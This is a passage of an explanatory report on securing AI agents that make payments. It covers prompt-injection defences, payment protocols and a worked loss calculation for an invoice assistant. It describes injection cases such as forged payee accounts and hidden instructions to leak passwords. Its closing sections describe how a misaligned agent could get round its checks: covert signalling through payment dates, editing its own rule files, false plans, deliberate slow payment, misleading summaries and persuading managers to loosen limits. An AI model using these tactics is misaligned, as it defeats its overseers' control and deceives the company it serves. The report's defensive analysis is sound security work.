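Kravchenko and colleagues compared FIDES with their own system, APPA, on two other benchmarks, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They configured FIDES themselves, in two ways. On the first benchmark, attacks against FIDES succeeded at most 3.3% of the time with ordinary prompts, and 5 to 31% when the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data. On the second, a set of office tasks they appear to have designed themselves, attacks against FIDES succeeded 26 to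 35% of the time. No attack succeeded against APPA in 1,320 runs.

These results are consistent with the zero on AgentDojo. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the policies they gave FIDES left out several rules the office tasks needed, such as exactly who may receive a document and which step must come first. On the first benchmark, one of the two set-ups didn't check what passed from the agent's memory to the user. FIDES can block only what its policy forbids, and even people who knew the system well wrote policies with large gaps.

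APPA also blocks a leak that the simple loop above would miss. One tool in the office tasks reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. If the program checks only the conversation's label before the call, it finds nothing secret, because nobody has read the ledger yet. APPA adds the label that the tool's result will have, so it blocks the call before anything is sent. This works only if someone has described the tool correctly.

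### Other designs that limit what untrusted text can do

FIDES is one of several designs intended to stop untrusted text from triggering a harmful action once an agent has read it. Willison summarises a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations that describes six such designs. They restrict what the agent can do to make it more resistant to attack.

The strictest design lets a model choose an action but never shows it the result. An assistant built this way could open the right form for a clerk but couldn't read an invoice. In a looser design, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the clerk asks it to send today's payment list to the finance director, a hostile entry on the list could change the text of the message but not the recipient. A third design gives each document to a separate helper, which may return only a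 yes or no. In the paper's example, an agent looks through files for this month's invoices and sends the matching ones to the accounts department. A fourth design removes the user's words from the conversation once the model has turned them into a database query, so a customer can't use them to talk a sales assistant into a discount.

The Dual LLM pattern is also among the six. Its weakness, as in the Novak example, is that the quarantined model can return an attacker's account number, and the privileged model will pass it on without seeing it. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, as Willison describes it, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and a special interpreter tracks where each value came from. If an email address came from untrusted text, the interpreter can check whether it is known and ask the user if it isn't.

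Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues that one decision about a whole request is too coarse. He is concerned about "authority laundering", in which text that should only serve as evidence ends up authorising an action. For example, a coding agent may use an error log to find the broken file, but the log shouldn't also determine which tool the agent uses, mark the repair as approved or cause the agent to run it twice. For every request, his system, CXI, therefore checks whether each important value came from a source that may set that value, whether the exact effect is permitted, and whether the action may happen at all, at that time and that number of times.

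For the invoice assistant, Novak's email could supply the invoice number and the amount, but not the account number or the words "approved by the finance director", and it couldn't cause a second payment. CXI ties the answers to one exact version of the request, so any later change makes them invalid. It also refuses a request if it can't establish where an important value came from.

Santos-Grueiro ran CXI on 400 coding tasks and found no unauthorised action. The agent completed 231 safely. In 73 cases the software couldn't interpret the model's output, in 61 the proposed change wasn't authorised, and in 35 an authorised change failed to solve the problem. CXI ensures that the agent carries out exactly the change that a validator approved, but whether the validator should have approved it depends on the people who wrote the rules.

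### Who writes the policy?

Every design so far needs someone to decide which data to trust and which actions to allow. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the developer makes these decisions by labeling each source of data and stating what each tool will accept. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports, and an attacker submits a report with a hidden instruction to post a file of passwords as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the file's contents are private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks the user.

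If the developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's results as trusted and public. If the invoice assistant's email tool were unlabelled, the software would treat every forged email as trusted, and the agent would still appear to work perfectly. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults are meant to prevent this kind of unnoticed mistake. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted.

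Companies that provide tools can supply labels too. GitHub now offers them with the tools that let agents use its service, marking content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that everything in a private repository came from someone reliable. If an employee copies a customer's email into a private bug report, any instruction hidden in the email is marked as trusted. Where a provider supplies no labels, Microsoft's gateway requires a description of each tool's output, a short program that works out the labels, and a policy. For an agent with dozens of tools, these take a lot of work to write and maintain. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

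A language model can do much of the drafting. With AgentCore, a developer describes a rule in plain English and the service translates it into Cedar. AWS then checks that the rule fits the tools and uses automated reasoning to test certain safety conditions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in which a model drafts Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and a company's written rules, and a critic looks for faults in the drafts.

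Without such checks, the drafts can be very poor. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote each policy in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% were wrong, for instance because they contained no active rule against the action. The model also left out the necessary condition 60% of the time when a rule depended on who owned a resource, and 44% of the time when it depended on a status. If the company's rule were "pay only suppliers whose status is approved", a policy with this fault would allow payments to any supplier. Checking that a policy is correctly written doesn't catch such faults.

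Automated reasoning can't settle which rule the company meant. "Pay suppliers up to 5,000 euros" could set a limit per invoice, per day or per supplier. A model has to pick one reading, and the resulting rule can be valid Cedar but set the wrong limit.

When the model is used also matters. Yu distinguishes between systems that use a model only to translate the policy and PolicyGuard, which also uses a model to judge the agent's calls while the agent runs. People can read and correct a translated policy before anyone relies on it, and the program then applies the same rules every time. If a model judges each call, the company again depends on a defence that sometimes fails, and an attacker may be able to influence what the model reads.

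Some researchers have a model write a new policy for each task. These policies can be stricter than a general one. For example, a policy for summarising one patient's visit can forbid the agent from mentioning other patients, since the task gives it no reason to. In *Environment Steering* (2026), researchers corrected the model's policies for ten tasks by hand, then gave it a sample of them as examples for writing the rest. They found that the policies improved safety and usefulness on their benchmarks, but warn that some may be too strict and others too loose. A company that runs thousands of tasks a day can't carefully review a new policy for each one, so it would probably have to set fixed limits that no generated policy can loosen.

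*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends treating a policy like any other program that may contain mistakes. Its suggestions include scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules, and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately adds an error to a rule to see whether any existing test fails. For the invoice assistant, the tester could delete the condition that the account number must be trusted. If every test still passes, none of them includes an email with a forged account number.

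## How can an agent pay without holding the means of payment?

When the invoice assistant asks to read a file, the company's own software can decide whether to allow it. A payment also involves outsiders. The seller wants to know that the buyer agreed, because a buyer who didn't may demand the money back. A mistaken bank transfer is often hard to reverse once the recipient has moved the money. When a payment goes wrong, the buyer, the seller, a bank or the agent's developer has to bear the loss.

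Online payment systems assume that a person clicked "buy" on a website they trust. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that agents break this assumption, so a seller can't tell whether the user approved a purchase or the agent made it up. A company could give its agent a card number, but a card number is a bearer secret, so anyone who steals it can use it. Newer schemes keep the number away from the agent and instead give the agent a credential that works only for certain purchases.

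### One purchase with signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current version, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but others can check it. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, and a closed mandate describes one exact purchase.

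In AP2's sample data, a user wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers and won't be there when the agent buys them:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of these sneakers from one named shop. It also drafts an open payment mandate for at most 200 dollars to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the user both drafts. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
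3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed offer with the item, the terms and the price, which is 199 dollars.
4. The agent completes a closed version of each mandate for this offer and signs both with its own key. Each contains a hash of the offer, a short code that changes if anyone alters the offer.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The credential provider checks the signatures, the shop and the amount, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
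6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the offer is unchanged and that the user allowed this item and this shop.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this offer, takes the payment and returns a signed receipt.

If the user is present, they approve and sign for the finished basket themselves.

In this example the agent chooses little more than when to buy. A user can give it more choice by listing several shops or two acceptable colours. A seller or credential provider that doesn't recognise a kind of limit in a mandate must treat it as failed, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

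The card details stay with the credential provider, and the agent needs only a description of the card, such as its last four digits. But AP2 lets one company fill several roles. If the agent's developer is also the credential provider, the separation depends on how that company builds its systems. The developer may also sign the open mandates with its own key on the user's behalf. Sellers then have to trust the developer to ask the user first and to keep the key away from the agent.

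AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so all the checks have to run in ordinary code. It is weaker against repeated purchases. A hijacked agent could use the same open mandate to sign for ten separate baskets at 199 dollars each, and each would satisfy the 200-dollar limit. AP2 forbids this but relies mainly on the agent's own software to comply, and it allows credential providers to refuse the duplicates without requiring them to. One passage assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the model. That is probably a slip, because another passage suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it. Without such code, or a credential provider that keeps count, the user could lose 1,990 dollars.

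### Limited tokens and card networks

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed a different standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which puts the limits in the payment token. The protocol's *Delegate payment* describes how the platform that runs the agent sends a card number, or a substitute number from the card network, to a payment provider's vault. The vault returns a token that works once, in one checkout session, up to a maximum amount in a stated currency (50 dollars in one sample) and until a stated time. The token is also limited to one seller, so a thief who copied it couldn't spend it at another shop.

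The model doesn't need to see the card number, but the platform's software handles the number on its way to the vault. The token request includes fraud scores but has no field for the user's signature, so the seller and the bank have to trust the platform's claim that the user agreed. A mandate gives them evidence they can check.

Several payment companies support these tokens. Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token, and PYMNTS's *Zip and Stripe Bring Flexible Payment Options to Agentic Transactions* (2026) reports that the instalment lender Zip will accept it. Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes another payment provider's beta version.

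The card networks focus on identifying the agent. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, says the key is to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy (Umoh, *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, October 2026). Mastercard's Agent Pay handles purchases for consumers, and Agent Pay for Machines lets automated systems pay one another within set limits. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have also released tools for managing the risk from agents and are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

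On November 13, OpenAI launched a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that agents can pay without access to the actual card details and that every purchase requires a security check. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) reports that the wallet uses payment tokens and that the check is a Face ID scan.

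| | AP2, user absent | Agentic Commerce Protocol token | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | Limits, before the agent shops | Depends on the platform | Each purchase |
| What limits the payment | Signed mandates | Amount, currency, seller, session and expiry of the token | A payment token and the user's approval |
| Who handles the card number | Credential provider | Platform and vault | Not the agent |
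| Status in late 2026 | Specification and sample programs | Available from some payment providers | Launched for ChatGPT Pro users in the US |

Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was sidelining Instant Checkout, its earlier attempt at shopping inside ChatGPT, in favour of retailers' own apps, though the protocol behind it seemed likely to continue. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate was three times lower when checkout took place inside ChatGPT than when shoppers were sent to Walmart's website.

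Purchases made while the user is absent need signed limits the most, but they seem to be at an earlier stage. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, and work on the specification has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. But AP2's sample programs still use mock payment providers, and its documentation places fully delegated purchases "in the near future". *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 as of early 2026.

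### How much could the invoice assistant lose?

Suppose the company keeps the bank login in its payment program and sets limits of 2,000 euros per payment and 5,000 euros in any 24 hours, to listed suppliers only. Someone hijacks the assistant, and the company notices and stops all payments after three days. If B is the account balance, D the daily limit and T the number of days until payments stop, the most the assistant can pay out is:

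L = min(B, D × T) = min(200,000, 5,000 × 3) = 15,000 euros

That is more than 90% below the 200,000 euros at risk if the assistant holds the bank login.

If the daily limit resets at midnight, a 72-hour period can include parts of four calendar days, so an attacker who begins just before midnight could take 20,000 euros in that time.

The limit of 2,000 euros per payment doesn't appear in the formula, because the assistant can reach the daily limit with three smaller payments. The per-payment limit mainly prevents large mistakes in a single payment, such as paying 14,800 euros for Novak's invoice of 1,480 euros. If the company also allowed only two payments a day, the cap would fall to 12,000 euros. But 40 invoices a month is already about two per working day, so a busy day would create a backlog. The company normally pays about 3,000 euros per working day, so if detection takes three days,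 the company can't lower the cap much below 9,000 euros without delaying real invoices.

Slow detection raises the cap quickly:

| Payments stop after | Most the assistant can pay out | Loss if suppliers return 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5,000 euros | 500 euros |
| 3 days | 15,000 euros | 1,500 euros |
| 7 days | 35,000 euros | 3,500 euros |
| 30 days | 150,000 euros | 15,000 euros |
| 40 days | 200,000 euros | 20,000 euros |

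A company that checks its account only when the monthly statement arrives could lose three quarters of its money despite the daily limit. Adding the monthly cap of 75,000 euros, applied to any 30-day period, would halve that loss. The company also has to count losses until payments stop, which may be later than when someone notices the problem. Signed mandates and tokens can remain valid until they expire or someone cancels them, so AP2 recommends keeping each open mandate valid only as long as the agent needs to finish its task.

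The last column assumes that the assistant can pay only genuine suppliers, most of whom would probably return money they weren't owed or count it towards the next invoice. If the assistant can edit the list of payees, a hijacker can add their own account and keep everything. The formula still gives 15,000 euros after three days, but the likely loss rises from 1,500 euros to the full amount. Detection may also take longer, because no honest supplier reports an unexpected payment. If the hijacker uses a name close to Novak's and nobody notices for a week, the loss grows to 35,000 euros. If the assistant can also edit the limits, the worst case is 200,000 euros again.

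The company could require a person to approve every new payee. It could also delay the first payment to each new payee by a week, so that anyone checking new payees has time to notice a strange name.

AP2's standard limits include a maximum per payment, a list of payees and a total budget for the whole mandate, but not the daily total used in this example. A clerk could set a daily limit by signing a new mandate each morning that has a budget of 5,000 euros and expires after 24 hours. AP2 also began with card payments and lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition, so for now the company's own payment program or its bank would have to apply the limits.

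### Cryptocurrency wallets

Cryptocurrency transfers are usually final, so a company can't count on getting 90% back unless the recipient chooses to return it. Anyone who copies a wallet's private key can also spend everything in the wallet. Mao and colleagues describe agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw in which the model controls this key directly or has authority to sign with it. An injected instruction could then empty the wallet in a single transfer.

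One recommendation is to keep the signing key away from the model and enforce spending limits where transactions are signed. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, can cap or delay each transfer. Such limits are hard to tamper with, but changing them costs a fee and takes time. A simpler precaution is to keep little money in the wallet. An agent with 100 euros can't lose more than that unless it can top up the balance itself.

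### What the user signed and what the user meant

A signature shows that the user approved a text, but the text may not describe what the user wanted. Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandates, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. A hijacked agent could draft a mandate for a worse product or an unfamiliar shop. The trusted surface would display the draft accurately, but the user might confirm it without reading closely, and every later check would then pass.

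Some wishes are also hard to turn into limits. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for at most 1,000 dollars. The standard limits cover sellers, items, amounts, dates and means of payment, but not closeness to a stage. Either the agent would have to convert that wish into a list of acceptable tickets, which it could get wrong, or developers would have to define a new kind of limit. A seller who is unsure whether an offer meets the request can require the user to return and confirm. That doesn't help if the request looks precise but is wrong. Umoh gives the example of an agent that stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date.

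Mao and colleagues discuss a related problem that arises later, when an agent turns its payment decision into an instruction. The agent may reason correctly and still send the wrong amount because it converts units incorrectly. This could easily happen with AP2, whose documentation defines the limit on a single payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and gives 1000.00 as an example of a total budget. A developer who entered cents where the software expected dollars would set a limit 100 times too high.

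The survey describes 12 ways in which an attack on one part of a payment system can cause harm in another. The four most urgent, according to the survey, involve injected instructions, false data from a tool, a tool that alters a payment after the agent has decided on it, and a plugin with a hidden backdoor. Signed mandates help most with altered payments and much less with false data. If a hostile tool replaces the shop's account with a thief's after the user has signed, the details no longer match the mandate and the payment fails. But if a hostile price-comparison tool hides the cheaper offers, the agent chooses a worse offer, and the payment still matches both the agent's decision and the user's limits.

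Mao and colleagues based the survey on 142 papers, specifications, industry reports and other documents, and they acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. Some of the 12 attacks have occurred or worked in demonstrations, while at least two are fairly speculative. They also warn that the most damaging attacks often build up gradually. This weakens the calculation for the invoice assistant, because the size of a theft affects how soon anyone notices it. A thief who gets onto the payee list and takes 500 euros a day for 60 days gets 30,000 euros, twice as much as from three days at the full limit.

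### Who bears the loss?

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports on a November discussion at a banking conference. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, and credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing a purchase. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

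Mandates would give banks the missing evidence. If an agent pays 250 dollars under a mandate for 200, the signed records show that a company in the chain should have refused the payment. The flight on the wrong date is harder to resolve, because the records would show that the agent kept to the budget the user approved, even though the user never wanted that flight. If "instructions" means the signed limits, the attorney's rule wouldn't cover this case either. AP2 treats mandates and receipts as evidence but leaves dispute resolution largely to the card networks.

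The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves the seller and its payment provider to handle refunds and chargebacks (reversals that a cardholder's bank can force) for purchases made with the protocol's tokens. OpenAI says its wallet preserves the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. A buyer who confirmed a purchase with a face scan may still find it hard to argue that they never authorised it.

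Mao and colleagues point out that an agent's model, framework and tools may come from different companies, and another company may operate it. Unless the law or a contract makes one of them responsible, none has enough reason to pay for thorough security. The invoice company is in an especially weak position because it pays by bank transfer, which card protections don't cover. Unless its bank or the assistant's developer has agreed to share the risk, it should plan to bear the 15,000 euro loss itself.

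## What does this protect against if the model itself is misaligned?

The 15,000 euro cap on the invoice company's loss would hold even if the assistant pursued an unintended aim without being hijacked. The payment program checks amounts and payees whatever the assistant's reason for paying, so it would still stop the assistant at the daily limit. Other protections, such as trust labels, are designed to guard against outside attackers, so a company worried about the model itself has to know which of its protections would still work.

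### A guarantee that covers every model

The strongest claim anyone can make for a broker is that, for every possible model M, the effects of M acting through broker B stay inside the set that the policy permits:

for every M: effects(M, B) ∈ Permitted

Here effects(M, B) is the sequence of actions that actually take place, and Permitted contains every sequence that follows the rules. The claim is about sequences because some rules, such as a cap on the monthly total, depend on earlier actions.

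"Every possible model" includes a model with a backdoor, a model that behaves well only during tests, and a model more able than any that exists today. Test results don't extend that far, since each failure rate describes one model facing one set of attacks. A broker's guarantee carries over when the company changes models, provided that three conditions hold:

- Every effect passes through the broker, as complete mediation requires.
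- The broker sees each effect correctly. If it approves 1,480 euros and the bank receives an instruction for 14,800, the approval is worthless.
- The model can't alter the broker, its rules or its records.

A misaligned agent may not need to break in to disable the checks on it, because the company's own rules may allow it to. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks agents' actions against written rules and assumes the agent may attempt anything. Its guarantee doesn't cover policies that allow an action that could compromise the monitor. For example, if a company lets a coding agent edit the folder that holds the payment rules, the agent can remove a limit without breaking any rule.

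### A proof that a computer checked

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind. In its main example, a security firm uses an agent to look for weaknesses in a client's website. The agent has to be good at attacking, so the firm can't make it harmless and instead writes a contract that limits what it may do. The agent may send at most 10,000 web requests, only to subdomains of example.com and only of two kinds that fetch information. It may send its findings only to the firm's dashboard.

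Before each action, a monitor checks that the target is in scope, the contract allows this kind of action, no rule forbids it, the action fits within the remaining budget, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved destination. In the example, a page on the client's site redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com, which looks similar but is out of scope. The monitor allows the request that leads to the redirect and blocks the one that would follow it. It also blocks the request when hidden text on a page gets the agent to try to send its findings to a stranger's site. It would block the same request from a model that tried to leak the findings of its own accord.

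The proof goes one request at a time and doesn't refer to the model. Let τ be the record of actions so far, and suppose that τ satisfies the contract. The monitor either refuses the next request or allows it. If it refuses, the record is still τ. If it allows the request, the new action has passed all five checks against τ, so the longer record satisfies the contract too. An empty record also satisfies the contract, so every record the monitor can produce does.

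Suppose the invoice company's contract for November caps total payments at 75,000 euros, and the assistant has already paid 74,000. The monitor blocks Novak's invoice for 1,480 euros, which would bring the total to 75,480, but would allow a bill for 900. The basic version of the contract counts totals over the contract's whole life, so a limit on any 24-hour period would need an extension to that version.

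David and colleagues checked their core theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The main theorem is almost obvious, since a monitor that lets through only permitted actions can produce only permitted records. It is useful mostly because it separates what the proof establishes from what a company has to establish for itself. Lean can't confirm that every real web request reaches the monitor or that the monitor receives an accurate description of it, so David and colleagues state both as assumptions. They present no working monitor or trials with an agent, so their paper offers no evidence on how hard the assumptions are to satisfy.

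They also explain why the monitor judges requests as they arrive instead of certifying tools in advance. Someone could write a tool that runs an arbitrary computation and attempts a forbidden action only if the computation finishes. A program that could always tell in advance whether such a tool was safe would solve the halting problem, which is provably impossible. The monitor doesn't need to predict what the tool will do, because it can refuse the forbidden request if it arrives.

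### The untrusted-model property

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a similar standard, the untrusted-model property, and tests a broker against it. A system meets the standard only if, even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs, the agent can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it, can't use a stolen credential from another program, and leaves a record that shows who authorised each action.

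The definition mentions only an attacker, but it also covers misaligned models, because an attacker with full control of a model could make it output anything a misaligned model might. Meeting the standard requires software outside the model to make every authorisation decision, since a hijacked model that controls access can grant it.

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python and compared it with a common arrangement in which all the agents share one broad token and the model decides what it may do. They tried four attacks: misusing an agent's authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded against the common arrangement and none against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach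 all 8,100 available actions with the shared token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

These results show that the broker's code does what its designers intended, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a company. Random or altered tokens have almost no chance of passing a cryptographic check, so the 200,000 forgeries mainly tested for programming errors. The figure of 1.5 reflects how narrow the simulated tasks were. The agents were scripts, so the tests didn't include a live model searching for a way out. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They also report that an attacker who steals a token can use it if they can also present the agent's identity, so the broker is only as reliable as its method of identifying the program that calls it.

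Even with a perfect broker of this kind, a misaligned sub-agent can misuse the one or two actions its task requires.

### Protections that assume a sound model

Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data by trust and secrecy, gives a weaker guarantee because Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's bills, and the assistant reads only the company's own records. A misaligned assistant could choose to pay a bill that is marked as disputed. The trust policy would allow the payment because every input is trusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that even an honest model working with trusted data can make mistakes as damaging as an attack.

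The assumption that the model can be trusted also matters for secrets. Costa and colleagues reason that if a company enforces the trust policy but not the secrecy policy, secret data can reach an outsider only through a decision based on trusted inputs, which "can be assumed to be intentional". If the model is misaligned, perhaps nobody intended the disclosure. *Flowsh* (2026), a more recent design that also tracks information flow, still treats the model as trusted.

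Declaring the model untrusted doesn't help if the rules still look for an outside attacker. Palumbo and colleagues use this rule to illustrate FORGE:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks an action only if it sends something outside the company, depends on untrusted input and carries secret data. Suppose a misaligned agent reads the payroll file and emails it to an outsider without first reading anything untrusted. The email doesn't depend on untrusted input, so the condition Tainted(a) is false and the rule doesn't block it. Deleting that condition would block the email, but it would also block the payroll data that the company's outside accountant needs. Another example rule blocks a protected action unless the record contains an approval for it. That rule works whether or not the model is misaligned, as long as the model can't create the approval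 itself.

Secrecy rules can hold against a misaligned model if their designers treat it as hostile from the start. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes its actions as Scala programs, and the compiler tracks which resources each piece of code can reach. The contents of secret files arrive in a sealed container. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but the compiler rejects any function that could write to a file, use the network or print. If the agent prints the container, the user sees the contents and the agent sees only asterisks. When a task requires understanding the text, a separate local model reads it, and its answer goes into another sealed container. The system's operator therefore has to trust the local model, but not the cloud model that runs the agent.

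Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They ran 120 trials that combined ordinary tasks with injected instructions, and 11 in which the user tried to get the secrets directly. When the agent used the sealed containers, no secret reached its output under either model tested. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Neither model was known to have hostile aims of its own. But the compiler applies the same checks whatever the model's reason for writing the code, so this result is more likely to hold for a hostile model than a measurement of good behaviour would be.

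A misaligned model could still signal a secret through something the rules don't track. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing, so code could run quickly for one secret value and slowly for another. FIDES doesn't track what an agent's choices reveal about secrets, a gap that *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) describes as deliberate. An honest model might leak a little this way by accident, but a misaligned one could use its choices as a code. If the assistant can pay Novak on any of 20 working days, the date it picks can convey about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) to someone at Novak who knows the code. The company could close this channel by letting the payment program set the date.

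### Can software check the reasons for an action?

FIDES asks whether untrusted data influenced an action. A different kind of check asks whether anything in the user's request or the records justifies the action, and it can therefore catch a bad action that the model chose from clean data. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built such a check, called ProvenanceGuard. It examines each proposed action that would change something, in three stages:

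1. Does the tool fit the task? If the clerk asks for a refund from Novak and the assistant proposes a payment to Novak, the check blocks it.
2. Does each value follow from the evidence? The amount may be a calculation, such as two months' rent at 850 euros, but 14,800 euros doesn't follow from an invoice for 1,480.
3. Is this the only reasonable reading of the request? "Deal with Novak's invoice" could mean pay it, dispute it or file it, so the assistant should ask.

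She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking a model whether the action was misaligned. They used 11 different models as the checker and two sets of recorded agent runs. In the first set, where most of the failures came from unclear requests, the single prompt missed 44.3% of the misaligned runs on average, and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. In the second set, which had a wider mix of errors, the single prompt missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the successful runs in the second set, 13.0% compared with 31.2% for the single prompt.

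Some strong checkers benefited from ProvenanceGuard only on the first set. When GPT-5 used ProvenanceGuard instead of the single prompt, the share of misaligned runs it missed fell from 27.3% to 2.6% on the first set but rose from 2.3% to 7.4% on the second. The second set had only 62 misaligned runs, so that rise could be due to chance.

She et al. use "misalignment" to mean that an agent misunderstands the user or makes unjustified assumptions, and they expressly exclude malicious agents. For honest misunderstandings, ProvenanceGuard closes much of the gap that FIDES leaves. It does far less against a model with aims of its own. It relies on the agent's own plan to explain what each action is for, so a misaligned assistant could write a plan that makes a harmful payment look necessary. Language models make most of the judgements, and they can be wrong or open to manipulation. ProvenanceGuard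 also doesn't check text that the agent composes freely, such as the body of an email. None of the recorded runs came from a model trying to get past the check.

The table compares how the main protections work against each threat, assuming that developers have built them correctly.

| Protection | Steered model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of credentials | The attacker can't copy the key | The model can't copy the key |
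| Fixed limits on payees, amounts and totals | Hold | Hold |
| Sandbox and egress control | Confine the agent to approved files and destinations | Do the same |
| Secrecy labels | Stop direct leaks | Stop direct leaks, but the model can signal through its choices |
| Trust labels | Stop actions that untrusted text may have prompted | Don't help if the model reads only trusted data |
| A separate model to read untrusted text | Keeps hostile instructions away from the planning model | Doesn't help if the planning model is misaligned |
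| Provenance check | May catch an action that the user's request doesn't support | Catches honest mistakes, but a false plan may mislead it |
| Approval by a person | Works if the person sees the real details and can judge them | Fails if the person relies on the model's account |

### Harm that the rules permit

A monitor can't observe intent. David and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a well-meaning model from a hostile one if both produce the same visible actions. A misaligned assistant can therefore do harm without ever making a request that the broker should refuse.

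A misaligned assistant could simply do the job badly. Suppose suppliers offer a 2% discount for prompt payment. If the assistant always submits its requests a day too late, the company loses up to 1,200 euros a month on its usual 60,000 euros of invoices, or up to 14,400 euros a year. That is almost as much as the cap on losses from a three-day hijacking. The assistant could also favour one supplier by paying its bills at once and leaving everyone else's until the last day, though each payment would be correct. The monitor that David and colleagues describe can block an action but can't make the agent pay promptly. A separate program could list the unpaid invoices every morning, which would reveal the delay but not the reason for it.

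The assistant may also write a monthly summary for the finance director. It could leave out a supplier's complaint, or state that someone inspected a repair when nobody did. A broker that compares payments with purchase orders doesn't check whether the summary is true. ProvenanceGuard skips such text, and David and colleagues' proof does not cover the contents of messages. The company can take totals and dates directly from the payment program's log, so the assistant can't misstate them. Someone has to ask the site manager whether the repair was inspected.

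Misleading advice can do harm without any request reaching the broker. If the assistant persuades the director to sign a three-year contract with an overpriced supplier, she signs it on her own authority, and the guarantee covers only what the model does through the broker. The assistant could also recommend raising the broker's payment limit, citing real delays that the current limit has caused. If the director agrees and raises it, the guarantee then applies to a larger set of permitted payments.

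Steps that each look acceptable can also add up to a bad result. Suppose the company lets the assistant order office supplies and pay for them within the monthly cap of 75,000 euros. Invoices normally use 60,000 of that, so by ordering a little too much of everything, the assistant could waste up to 15,000 euros a month, or 180,000 a year, without breaking a rule. A yearly limit on supplies would prevent most of that, if the company thought to set one. Other patterns are harder to prevent with a limit. The assistant might move orders to a single supplier over many months, each time for a plausible reason such as price or delivery time, until the company can't easily do without that supplier.

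### Is this security or alignment?

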